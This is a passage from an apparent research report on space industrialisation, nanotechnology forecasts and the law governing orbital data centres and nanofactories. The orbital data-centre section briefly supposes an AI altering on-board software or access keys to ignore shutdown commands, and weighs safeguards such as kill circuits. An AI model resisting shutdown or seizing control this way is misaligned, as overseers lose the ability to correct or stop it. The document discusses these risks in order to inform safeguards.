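Moorhouse began with accidental collisions between satellites, whose fragments can hit other satellites and produce more fragments, a chain reaction called Kessler syndrome. He thinks this is more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep breaking disposal rules and don't get much better at avoiding or removing debris. The debris would badly damage satellites, which stay in the crowded region for years, but would not seriously threaten rockets leaving Earth orbit, which cross it in minutes. He estimates that debris would currently destroy about one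 in two million of these rockets.

If the expected number of fatal collisions during a rocket's ascent is C, its chance of getting through is e⁻ᶜ. In a very pessimistic scenario after Kessler syndrome, C is 0.25, so 78% of rockets would survive and each success would take about 1.28 launches on average. Leaving Earth would be expensive but still possible.

Deliberate debris could be worse, because a rocket's chance of getting through falls steeply as the expected number of collisions rises. At seven expected collisions, only about one rocket in 1,100 would get through. Moorhouse's calculations for this case assume that every fragment is of the most damaging size and that every hit is fatal, neither of which would be true in practice. Rockets today have little protection because they hardly need it, and he expects shielding to make a great difference. Shielding would add weight, but a country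 with cheap launches could afford that.

The attacker would also have to make a huge number of launches before anyone intervened. Other countries can see launch sites and could attack them, and customers and launch companies already inspect payloads. Launching from the Moon would be no easier, because the material would have to slow down to stay in low Earth orbit. Rivals might also use the time to launch their own spacecraft, which would only need to be good enough to obstruct the attacker. An attacker strong enough to withstand all this could probably dominate the world directly and would have little need for debris.

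Moorhouse said in the discussion of *Could space debris block access to outer space*, a summary of the research, that the subject had seemed potentially very important before he studied it and now seemed much less so. He still worries about losing the satellites that watch for missile launches and check arms control agreements, because their loss could make a nuclear first strike more tempting. Air University's *Risks to the Strategic Domain of Space from an Ablation Cascade*, a US Air Force research proposal, raises the related concern that an enemy with no satellites might start a chain reaction to deprive the United States of its satellites.

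Armed satellites might be a better way to block launches. One reader pointed out that a climbing rocket is fragile and easy to see, and harder to armour than its cargo because it is so much larger. But the satellites would have to be spread around the whole planet, so a rival could overwhelm the few overhead by launching many rockets at once from one place. Ground weapons can also target satellites. Such a blockade would face many of the same problems as an orbital missile shield, and building one would be an openly hostile act.

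### Secrecy and force

A first mover would have an easier time if nobody noticed what it was building. Stone suggests it could pass itself off as an asteroid-mining company for years. Thin collectors are almost invisible edge-on, and work on the far side of the Sun can't be seen from Earth. He gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and doesn't expect it to work for long. A reader objected that the necessary research programme would be larger than Apollo, and therefore hard to hide.

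Waste heat would reveal a large swarm in any case. Collectors that caught a billionth of the Sun's light would take in about twice as much sunlight as reaches the Earth, and would radiate nearly all of it as heat. Infrared telescopes away from the Earth would almost certainly detect that. Secrecy could therefore protect a project in its early years but not once it became overwhelming, though by then it might be too late for others to catch up.

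Rivals might still be able to stop the leader. A young space industry would depend on a few factories and on chips from Earth, so rivals could cut off its supplies, sabotage its launches or destroy its equipment. Davidson deliberately leaves military action out of his analysis, but it may be the main reason to doubt that anyone could outgrow the world peacefully. A country reduced to 2% of world output could still have nuclear missiles, and the leader could not safely give that country orders until it could reliably stop those missiles.

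The same facts make a war more likely. A government that expected to become powerless would have a reason to attack while it still could, and the leader would have a reason to strike first if it feared such an attack. Rivals would also find it hard to judge when to act. In the opening example, the leader takes 15 years to go from 60% of output to 86%, then only another 18 months to reach 98%. During most of that time, its growth would look like ordinary economic success, which few governments would go to war to prevent.

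## Forecasts and what they assume

Kokotajlo's case that a six-month lead could be decisive depends on something like nanotechnology arriving soon after superintelligence. Informed people's estimates of when that technology will arrive range from ten years to three centuries away. Most published dates are one person's guess, and most of the rest come from very small groups.

### Where the numbers come from

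The most careful estimate is from 2022, by Ben Snodin, who has a PhD in a relevant field. He defines "advanced nanotechnology" as technology that could make a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of goods within three days. He put the chance that this is possible at 20–70%, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4–5%. 80,000 Hours repeats both figures and his warning that the guess is unstable.

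Open Philanthropy's 2015 assessment draws on interviews with five people. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, both advocates, gave the earliest dates. Richard Jones, Philip Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to the foundation, expected the technology later. The foundation could not tell how much the five really disagreed, because they may have had different levels of capability in mind.

For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom asked people at an Oxford conference to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. The answers imply a minimum chance that a technology will arrive by then, though not a date. Anyone who gives a 25% chance that molecular nanotechnology weapons will kill a million people must think it at least 25% likely that such weapons will exist. The figures are probably too high, because the respondents had chosen to attend a conference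 on catastrophes and because Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

Two websites host live forecasts. Metaculus combines people's predictions, but only three people had answered its question about atomically precise manufacturing by July 2026. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* uses roughly Snodin's definition and stood at 13% in May 2026. That is hard to believe, because *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* stood at 14% and sets a much easier target, requiring only nanoscale machines that can assemble small molecules into something useful. Together, the prices imply that if anyone met the easier target before 2030, there would be a 93% chance of a cheap, fast nanofactory by the same deadline. Each market had only about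 15 traders.

Jordan Stone thinks construction of a Dyson swarm could start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on AI, though elsewhere in the same essay he says five to twenty years. He expects a full swarm to take another 20 to 60 years, based largely on his unpublished changes to Armstrong and Sandberg's model. When Kokotajlo asked where that range came from, Stone said to treat it as a subjective opinion.

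The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) is about the start of construction. Manifold's *Before what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?* has a far harder criterion, capturing at least 1% of the Sun's output.

| Who and when | Event | Condition | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snodin, 2022 | Advanced nanotechnology by 2040 | None | 4–5% | One person's judgement |
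| Snodin, 2022 | The same | Arrives before transformative AI | 1–2% | One person's judgement |
| Snodin, 2022 | Median arrival date | It is physically possible | 2110 | One person's judgement |
| Robin Hanson, economist, 2013 | Something similar | None | 100–300 years | One person's judgement |
| Drexler and Phoenix, 2014–15 | APM that could change society | Large investment and an agreed route | Possibly within a decade | Interviews with two advocates |
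| Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone, 2014 | The same | None | Later, no date | Interviews with three scientists |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Nanotechnology weapons kill a million / a billion / everyone by 2100 | None | 25% / 10% / 5% | Informal survey |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | A nanotechnology accident does so | None | 5% / 1% / 0.5% | Informal survey |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | APM at one atom per second | None | August 2045 | Three forecasters |
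| Manifold, May 2026 | Cheap, fast APM before 2030 | None | 13% | 15 play-money traders |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013 | Mercury fully dismantled | All the technology is ready | 31 years | Model |
| Stone, about 2025 | Dyson swarm construction starts | Depends mainly on AI | 2035–2060 | One person's judgement |
| will_aldred's question, November 2025 | Dyson swarm under construction | Five years after AGI | 0.3% | 46 forecasters |
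| Manifold, live market | Swarm captures 1% of sunlight | None | 1.8% by 2050, about 16% by 2100 | Seven play-money traders |

Snodin's estimate of 2110 applies only if the technology is possible. If the chance that it is possible is below 50%, there is no year by which it is more likely than not to exist. He guessed that researchers had made about 10% of the necessary progress in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take 315 years, so even the 2110 estimate assumes that progress will average more than three times that pace.

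One critic thought Snodin's estimate of 4–5% was far too high and put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 below one in 10,000. The critic argued that no current research programme was heading there and that success would take several breakthroughs in a row within about three generations of graduate students. Snodin replied that 99.99% confidence is hard to justify, because in very unlikely cases an unnoticed assumption usually turns out to be false. The critic worried that this reasoning gives every scenario about the same small probability, however specific it is. The complaint is fair, but an estimate of one in 10,000 leaves almost no room for the possibility that AI will change the pace of research.

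### How earlier predictions turned out

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler predicted molecular assemblers within 30 years. That period ended in 2016, and nobody has built one. According to Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing*, Drexler said in 2022 that the field was still building tools to build other tools.

In *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), Peter McCluskey blames politics and money for the forecast's failure. He thinks Drexler assumed that some government could still run something like the Manhattan Project, which he believes the United States could do only from about 1940 to 1969. He also thinks private investors would not fund the work instead, because they might have to wait 10 to 20 years for a return and the first assemblers would mostly help other people build better ones.

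This explains why nobody funded the work, but it doesn't show whether the work would have succeeded with funding. Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field. CBN's later C$220 million project is roughly that size, so it is a partial test. It has produced the best experiments so far, but nothing close to a factory.

The decade that Drexler and Phoenix mentioned is also over. Because researchers never agreed on a route, their forecast did not strictly fail, but it also offers little evidence that they were right. Advocates have generally expected too much too soon, as the Nanofactory Collaboration did with its hopes for 2023 and the head of NASA did with his ten-year timeline for a lunar factory. Sceptics have made mistakes too. CBN reported placing its carbon pairs less than three years after titotal had called that too hard.

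Elon Musk's dates for space projects have mostly been too early. SpaceX announced its Falcon Heavy rocket in 2011 and aimed to fly it in 2013, but first flew it in February 2018. In 2017 Musk hoped to land cargo on Mars in 2022 and people in 2024, and SpaceX has done neither. But in 2015 he said satellite internet would take about five years, and Starlink opened to the public in late 2020. Orbital data centres are much more like Starlink than like a Mars landing, so judging his forecasts for them by his record on Mars may be too harsh.

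In January 2026, Musk said that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket took more than three times as long as planned. If Musk's AI forecast slipped by the same factor, it would come true between late 2032 and 2036, close to Google's estimate that launch prices will become competitive in the mid-2030s. One delayed rocket is weak evidence that his forecasts tend to be too early.

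### How AI dates move the others

Snodin calculated part of his estimate from the date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He multiplied three guesses:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (AI then delivers it by 2040) ≈ 3%

He added the 1–2% chance that nanotechnology arrives first. The 16% now looks low to many people. Raising it to 80% and keeping his other guesses would change the result from 3% to 16%. The last guess should rise as well, because AI that arrived earlier would have more time to do the work.

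Forecasts for AI itself vary widely, partly because forecasters define the milestone differently. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI outperforms the best human programmers early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group's central estimates for when AI could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company have since ranged from about 2028 to the early 2030s.

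At the other end is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it arrives by then. AGI here means AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The overall median is later than 2050 because it includes the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

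The median forecast of about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters falls in between. In July 2026 it was October 2032. Their definition of "general AI" requires passing several tests, including assembling a model car from instructions. It is the only one of the three definitions that includes physical work, though a model car is much easier to build than a steelworks.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive therefore can't be used as a forecast of when factories or nanomachines will. On Will_aldred's Metaculus question, forecasters put the chance that a Dyson swarm would be under construction five years after AGI at 1% in December 2024 and 0.3% about a year later. In the Manifold market *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take for...*, ten traders expected a much shorter delay before the first assembler, with a 51% chance of six months to a year and a 30% chance of more than two years.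 The two results are compatible, because superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI and an assembler is a much smaller project than a swarm, but ten traders are too few for a reliable estimate.

People also confuse when an AI could build something with when it would be built. *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?* reports Paul Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that such an AI will exist by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. The Dyson sphere was a way to describe how capable the AI would be, and even such an AI would need decades to build one unless its machines multiplied extremely quickly.

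The following table shows how much depends on what happens after AGI. It assumes eight years from AGI to a working 100-ton factory in space, which then doubles about 31 times to produce 165 billion tonnes of solar collectors, enough to catch a billionth of the Sun's light.

| Doubling time | If AGI arrives in 2030 | If AGI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2041 | 2061 |
| Six months | 2053 | 2073 |
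| One year | 2069 | 2089 |

Moving AGI from 2030 to 2050 adds 20 years, while changing the doubling time from a month to a year adds 28, so someone who follows every AI forecast but ignores doubling times could still be wrong by decades. People who do not assume an industrial explosion expect even modest construction in space to take a long time. In Metaculus' *When will the first O'Neill cylinder variant be completed?* (2021), 35 forecasters gave a median of 2097 for the first large rotating space habitat, with a 21% chance of completion after 2199.

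### What would change a reasonable person's mind

Forecast dates for nanotechnology depend most on how many experiments an AI would need to develop it. If an AI proposed twenty untried reactions for placing atoms, and an independent laboratory got fifteen to work at the first attempt, sceptics should bring their dates forward by decades. Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence could manage with very few experiments, but this would look much less plausible if only one or two of the reactions worked and the next twenty went no better.

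Faster instruments would make the need for many experiments less of an obstacle. In *Pico Perfect Placement*, Robert Wolkow claims that a new positioning device cuts the time per atom on silicon from hundreds of seconds to a millisecond. He works at the University of Alberta and at Quantum Silicon, a company that would benefit if he is right. If other laboratories confirm that the device can build structures at that speed, as well as move the probe, someone could reach one atom per second long before the Metaculus date of 2045. A nanofactory would still be far off, because even at a millisecond per atom, one machine would need nearly six years to build a cubic micrometre of diamond.

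The main uncertainty for automated industry is when robots will handle unfamiliar work without supervision. If a foundry or mine published six months of records showing that its robots needed less than three minutes of human help an hour, including help with repairs, that would be much better evidence than videos of robots folding laundry, which show little about this. It would also be a strong sign if the number of robots in the world doubled every year for three years. If AI could do nearly all office work but robots still needed constant help five years later, forecasters should push back their dates for an industrial explosion.

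Few of these forecasters say whether they assume that governments will allow the technology. In Binder's model, a two-year wait for every new building lengthens a thousandfold expansion from about 9 years to 14. Outright bans could delay it much longer if they held. The best evidence that they would hold would be a government refusing to approve a very profitable robot factory while a rival country was building one. If governments began exempting such factories from ordinary permits, forecasters should expect faster growth.

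It is also unclear whether very short doubling times follow from known physics. In a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill argue for weekly doublings and say that self-improvement is more likely in physical industry than in software. A listener replied that the bottleneck in manufacturing has always been tooling and supply chains, not design. A workshop that made 90% of its own mass within a few months would be good evidence for Davidson and MacAskill's view, especially if the copy then made another copy just as quickly, since people could have given the first workshop a lot of unnoticed help. If each generation took longer than the last, weekly doublings would look very unlikely.

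The physics of nanomachines is easier to test. Snodin's critic noted that some of the best nanoscale bearings, made of nested carbon tubes, seem to have orders of magnitude more friction than Drexler calculated. That much friction would make the machines run more slowly, so they would take longer to copy themselves. A bearing that ran at full speed with friction close to Drexler's figure would remove one of the better reasons for doubt.

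Snodin expects years of warning before advanced nanotechnology arrives, with companies and universities working on it openly, as they do on AI. Outsiders might detect even a secret project if the relevant scientists suddenly stopped publishing, but they can also miss such signs, as Open Philanthropy did with CBN's forerunner. Snodin also points out that if the technology arrives within 20 years, progress will probably have been surprisingly fast, which would shorten the warning and leave people less time to prepare.

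## Existing law and proposed safeguards

Governments have more existing law to build on for space than for nanotechnology. A binding treaty has covered space since 1967. The only rules written for atomically precise manufacturing (APM) seem to be voluntary guidelines, which a small group, mostly APM advocates, began drafting in 1999.

### The Outer Space Treaty

All the major space powers belong to the Outer Space Treaty. The United Nations (2002) publishes its text along with four later treaties that develop parts of it. These articles matter most here:

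| Article | Rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| II | No country may appropriate space or any celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means | Who owns material dug out of the ground |
| IV | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space, and no military bases or weapons tests on celestial bodies | Conventional weapons in orbit |
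| VI | Countries are responsible for what their companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise them | How close the supervision must be |
| VIII | The country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it | How this applies to data and software on board |
| IX | Countries must consult others before doing anything likely to cause harmful interference | What happens if they can't agree |
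| XII | Countries may visit each other's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, after reasonable notice and on a reciprocal basis | Anything in orbit |

No agency enforces these rules, and any member can leave with a year's notice. Industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold before the withdrawal took effect.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty would not stop the United States from putting Golden Dome's missile interceptors in orbit, as long as they weren't nuclear. The treaty doesn't define weapons of mass destruction, so it is unclear whether equipment for steering asteroids could count as one. The rules for the Moon are stricter and ban tests of any type of weapon. But a mass driver that launches satellites is a peaceful installation, even though its owner could later aim it at the Earth.

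### Mining and sunlight

Lawyers disagree about whether space mining breaks Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. Supporters compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. Opponents reply that the treaty forbids appropriation "by means of use", and that a mine uses up the ground it occupies.

The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens and companies own the resources they extract in space, while disclaiming any American sovereignty there. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* reports that Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. These laws protect a company in its own country's courts, but they can't settle what the Outer Space Treaty means for other countries.

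The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, take the same view of mining. They are political commitments with no legal force. More than 40 countries have now signed, but China and Russia have a rival lunar programme with its own rules. The Accords also provide for temporary "safety zones" around a country's operations, and other countries are expected to coordinate before entering them. These zones could matter a great deal near the lunar poles, because only a few small areas there get nearly constant sunlight, and a factory elsewhere would have to survive two weeks of darkness at a time.

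An earlier attempt to share resources, the Moon Agreement of 1979, failed because the biggest space powers never joined. It committed its members to set up an international system for managing lunar resources once mining was about to become feasible. A UN working group is discussing the subject again, but progress is slow.

The Outer Space Treaty doesn't mention sunlight. A company that surrounded the Sun with collectors would own the collectors without having to claim the Sun. Other countries could argue that catching most of the light is appropriation by use, and that it violates Article I, which makes space free for all countries to use. If the company's collectors shaded theirs, they could also complain of harmful interference, but the treaty would entitle them only to consultations. The treaty sets no threshold between catching a billionth of the light, which would hardly affect anyone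 else's access, and catching nearly all of it, which would end that access.

Some people argue that Article II binds only countries, so companies could claim territory for themselves. Most space lawyers reject this, because Article VI makes countries responsible for their companies, and a country can't grant a title it isn't allowed to hold.

According to the trade magazine POWER, the treaties offer little guidance even on large commercial structures in Earth orbit. The nearest working precedent is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and positions in the crowded geostationary orbit. Its powers come from regulating radio, so a swarm that communicated only by laser would largely fall outside them.

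### Who controls a data centre in orbit

Jurisdiction over an orbital data centre starts with the country that registers the satellites, according to the International Bar Association's *In orbit*. The satellites pass over dozens of other countries every day without coming under their authority.

The law on data is less settled. The Atlantic Council argues that no legal framework covers who owns space data or where it may go, because the treaties deal with launched objects, but this is probably too strong. D.C. Bar's *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?* explains that European privacy law might apply if a satellite monitored people in the EU, or if an EU country had registered it, much as the law already applies in embassies. The EU's highest court has not ruled on this. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes treating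 a satellite licensed in the United States as American soil for privacy and export controls, to remove the doubt.

Even perfectly clear authority would not put anyone in reach of the machines.

| Task | Data centre on land | Data centre in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect it | Officials of the host country can enter and count the chips | The registering country can demand records, but can't routinely visit |
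| Order it to shut down | The host country | The registering country, through the operator |
| Enforce the order | Send police or cut the power line | Seize ground stations, block signals or destroy satellites |
| Act from another country | Diplomacy, sanctions or force | The same, or refuse to host ground stations |

Cutting the links to a satellite isolates its computers but doesn't stop them, because the satellite makes its own electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre would consist of about 8,300 satellites, so destroying it would take thousands of interceptors and leave a great deal of debris.

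The operator can send a shutdown command. Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?* that SpaceX's backup radio links can carry commands, so the company could still reach a satellite whose laser had failed. But the software on board has to accept the command, and an AI that had changed the software or the access keys could ignore it. A separate circuit could switch off the chips whenever an authorised signal stopped arriving. Operators would probably resist this, because anyone able to jam the signal could shut down the whole data centre.

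Mondaq's *When Satellites Think For Themselves* lists auditing as one of three gaps in the law on orbital AI. The other two are who authorised a system to make decisions and who is liable when it goes wrong. Chip makers could partly solve the auditing problem with hardware that signs a report of the software it is running. Inspectors would have to check that hardware before launch, because they could not do so afterwards.

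Over several years, the advantage would shift back to governments on Earth. Satellites that last about five years need constant replacement, so a government that controlled the factories and launch sites could gradually shut down an orbital data centre by withholding replacements. It would lose this control if the replacements came from the Moon.

Legal rights could give satellite customers almost no practical control over their access to a service. The Space Review describes commercial satellite operators halting sales of images of a conflict region under pressure from the US government. Countries that relied on American or Chinese satellites for computing could lose access in the same way, even if they legally owned all the data stored on them.

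Mondaq's *Not Just Science Fiction* notes that no single US regulator covers orbital data centres, and counts four applications to the FCC, for about 1.24 million satellites in total. The FCC mainly regulates radio, and Mondaq's *Bringing Order To Orbit* describes doubts about how far its powers extend beyond that. Under an executive order, the Department of Commerce is to evaluate ways of regulating novel space activities. The licence that the FCC granted SpaceX in November runs for 15 years from the first working satellite, according to IBTimes UK. Its reported conditions cover deadlines, debris and radio links, and do not restrict what AI the satellites may run.

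Liability law fills little of this gap. The treaty makes countries liable for damage their space objects cause, but it was written with collisions and falling wreckage in mind. A cyberattack by an AI running in orbit would not obviously qualify. Foley Hoag's *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026) adds that hardly anyone has used the liability rules, and that many satellite contracts make each party bear its own losses.

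### Guidelines for nanotechnology

No treaty or national law appears to regulate atomically precise manufacturing (APM) specifically, though general laws would cover some of its products. International conventions ban chemical and biological weapons however they are made, so a nerve agent from a nanofactory would be as illegal as one from a chemical plant. Small mechanical weapons might not be covered. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) warns that weapons based on molecular nanotechnology may fall outside existing arms control treaties. Chemical safety laws cover some nanoscale materials, but they deal with toxicity, not self-replicating machines.

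The Foresight Institute's guidelines came out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, whose participants included Drexler and Merkle. In the 2000 version, the institute asked developers never to build replicators that could copy themselves in nature, to discourage evolution in their machines, and to keep a record of every copy. It wanted to limit the means of developing the technology to "responsible actors" who had accepted the guidelines, and to put those who refused at a commercial disadvantage. Companies that complied might get cheaper insurance. By 2004 Jacobstein had rewritten the guidelines as scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate themselves.

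The drafters modeled their guidelines on the rules for genetic engineering that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in the 1970s. Privately funded laboratories submitted their plans for NIH review even though they didn't have to, which shows that scientists will sometimes accept voluntary rules. But the NIH had advantages that the Foresight Institute lacks. The NIH paid for much of the research, and genetic engineering already existed, so researchers could learn which precautions worked and relax the others. Jacobstein acknowledges that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation made it harder to get the guidelines accepted.

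### Safeguards built into the machines

Phoenix and Drexler's main technical proposal was to build only machines that can't work outside a factory. The guidelines add other safeguards, which designers could combine. All of them protect better against accidents than against someone who wants to remove them.

| Safeguard | How it works | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed factory | The machines need a sealed workspace, power, cooling and prepared chemicals | Someone uses the factory to build machines that don't |
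| Supplied parts or "vitamins" | Copying requires an ingredient that doesn't exist in nature | Someone stockpiles the ingredient or learns to make it |
| External instructions | The machines store no plans and follow encrypted broadcasts | Someone steals the keys or adds a memory |
| Scrambled plans | Any copying error makes the stored plans unreadable, so mutants can't work | Someone deliberately writes new plans |
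| Expiry date | The machines stop working after a set time | Someone resets the clock |

The strongest protection against runaway copying is probably to send the machine its instructions from outside instead of storing them in it. In von Neumann's terms, the machine has no tape, the stored description it would need to copy itself, so a copy that escapes can't make another. But this gives enormous power to whoever sends the instructions, and a hostile AI that sent them would control the factory.

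An expiry date would contain self-replicating machines only if it were a calendar date that every copy inherited. If each machine instead worked for ten days from the day it was made and copied itself once a day, one machine would become about 1,000 before the first expired.

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, proposed a self-contained, centrally controlled nanofactory that could be widely used but could not make dangerous products. This would deal with misuse as well as accidents, but someone would have to decide which products to allow. A government that made those decisions for every nanofactory could cut off its opponents' supplies. The restrictions on each nanofactory would also need to withstand attack by the most capable AI systems of the time. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls.

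### Proposals for governments

**Payload inspection.** In *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Fin Moorhouse recommends more thorough payload inspection to stop anyone from deliberately filling an orbit with debris. A load of sand or ball bearings would be easy to recognise. Checking AI hardware would be much harder. At the pace implied by SpaceX's final deadline, inspectors would have to examine nearly 700 satellites a day, so they would probably have to check the production line and test samples. If a government were itself the offender, inspection would be useful only if it involved foreign inspectors. The treaty lets countries ask to observe one another's launches, but it gives them no right to inspect the cargo.

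**Sharing resources in advance.** 80,000 Hours suggests agreeing on how to allocate property in space before anyone can take it. Governments care little about gains in the distant future, so they might be generous about them now. If two rivals each believe they have a 60% chance of winning everything, and care only about their expected share, both will prefer a race to an equal split. But half the output of a complete Dyson swarm would be about 3 trillion times current human energy use, so a government that cared about security should prefer the certain half. The agreement would be hardest to reach once one side knew it was ahead, and hardest to enforce once that side no longer needed anyone else.

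**Limits on self-replicating machines.** A ban would be difficult to define, because the world economy is already a self-replicating system if its workers count as part of it. A law could instead limit closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make, so that every automated system had to import some parts. A system with 99% closure would have to import 10,000 tonnes of parts to add a million tonnes of machinery, which customs officers would be very likely to notice. At 99.99% it would need only 100 tonnes, or about one cargo plane load. The limit would therefore have to apply well before full closure, and owners would have a strong commercial reason to exceed it.

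**Monitoring AI-run factories.** If a factory's machinery doubled once a year, inspectors who visited every three months would find 19% more each time and could still react. With weekly doubling, they would need to continuously monitor electricity, heat, materials and output. For nanotechnology, Wen (2024), in *Differential Nanotechnology Development*, repeats Ben Snodin's suggestion to identify the leading research groups and watch for unexpected breakthroughs. She thinks patents would be a weak control because proving that someone has copied a nanoscale device takes expensive microscopes. She expects this to discourage companies from filing patents, which would make progress harder to follow. But CBN has filed patents for years, so they can still be useful to anyone watching the field.

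Jacobstein wants governments to develop monitoring and countermeasures alongside the technology. But a factory that can mass-produce sensors and interceptors could also make weapons, and a country with good defences might feel safer about attacking. Defences that don't need advanced factories, such as better air filters, faster vaccine production and secure computer systems, avoid most of this problem and would be useful even if nobody built a nanofactory.

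### Too early or too late

Umbrello and Baum describe the timing problem as a case of the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what it will do. By the time people know, companies and scientists have invested too much to give it up easily.

Those who think regulation is premature point out that nobody knows what a nanofactory would look like, or whether one is possible. Some ethicists object even to studying APM, because doing so takes attention from existing nanotechnology and makes speculation look respectable. The precautionary principle doesn't settle the matter, since APM might cause one catastrophe and prevent another. Strict rules could also drive research underground or give the lead to countries that ignored them. Jacobstein argues that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. Wen adds that publicity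 might speed up dangerous work, especially if it stressed military uses.

Early rules can also favour the companies that are already ahead. SpaceX has its licence, while the FCC is still reviewing other companies' applications, and early applicants may get first claim on scarce radio frequencies. If only approved "responsible actors" could develop nanofactories, the first approved companies would have a strong incentive to limit further approvals. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, urges the United States to take anticompetitive behaviour by the major companies seriously while it works with other countries on better rules for space.

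Supporters of such rules can point to decisions already being made without them. Morgan Lewis' *For Orbital Data Centers, NEPA Could Be the Next Frontier* (2026) describes a July 2026 petition that asked the FCC to pause all orbital data centre applications until it had studied their combined effects on the environment and astronomy. The FCC approved SpaceX's plan four months later. Mondaq's *When Satellites Think For Themselves* estimates that governments have 18 to 24 months to act before commercial and political rivalry makes agreement much harder. That figure is a lawyer's judgement, not a calculation, but 80,000 Hours also thinks arms control may be easiest before anyone has built or tested a weapon.

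Early regulation of space has had mixed results. Governments banned weapons of mass destruction in orbit before any country depended on them and before anyone had landed on the Moon. But they left mining unresolved, as it remains almost 60 years later. The Moon Agreement was also early, and it failed because it asked the leading countries to give up too much. Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026) presents a paper arguing that the treaties were drafted for a few states launching a few objects, whereas one company now owns most of the more than 14,000 active satellites.

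Some measures would impose little burden even if the technology never arrived. Governments could require companies to report any automated factory that passed a set level of closure or doubled in less than a set time. Hardly any company would have to report anything today, so the rule would not protect incumbents. Officials also would not have to predict which technology would reach those thresholds first.
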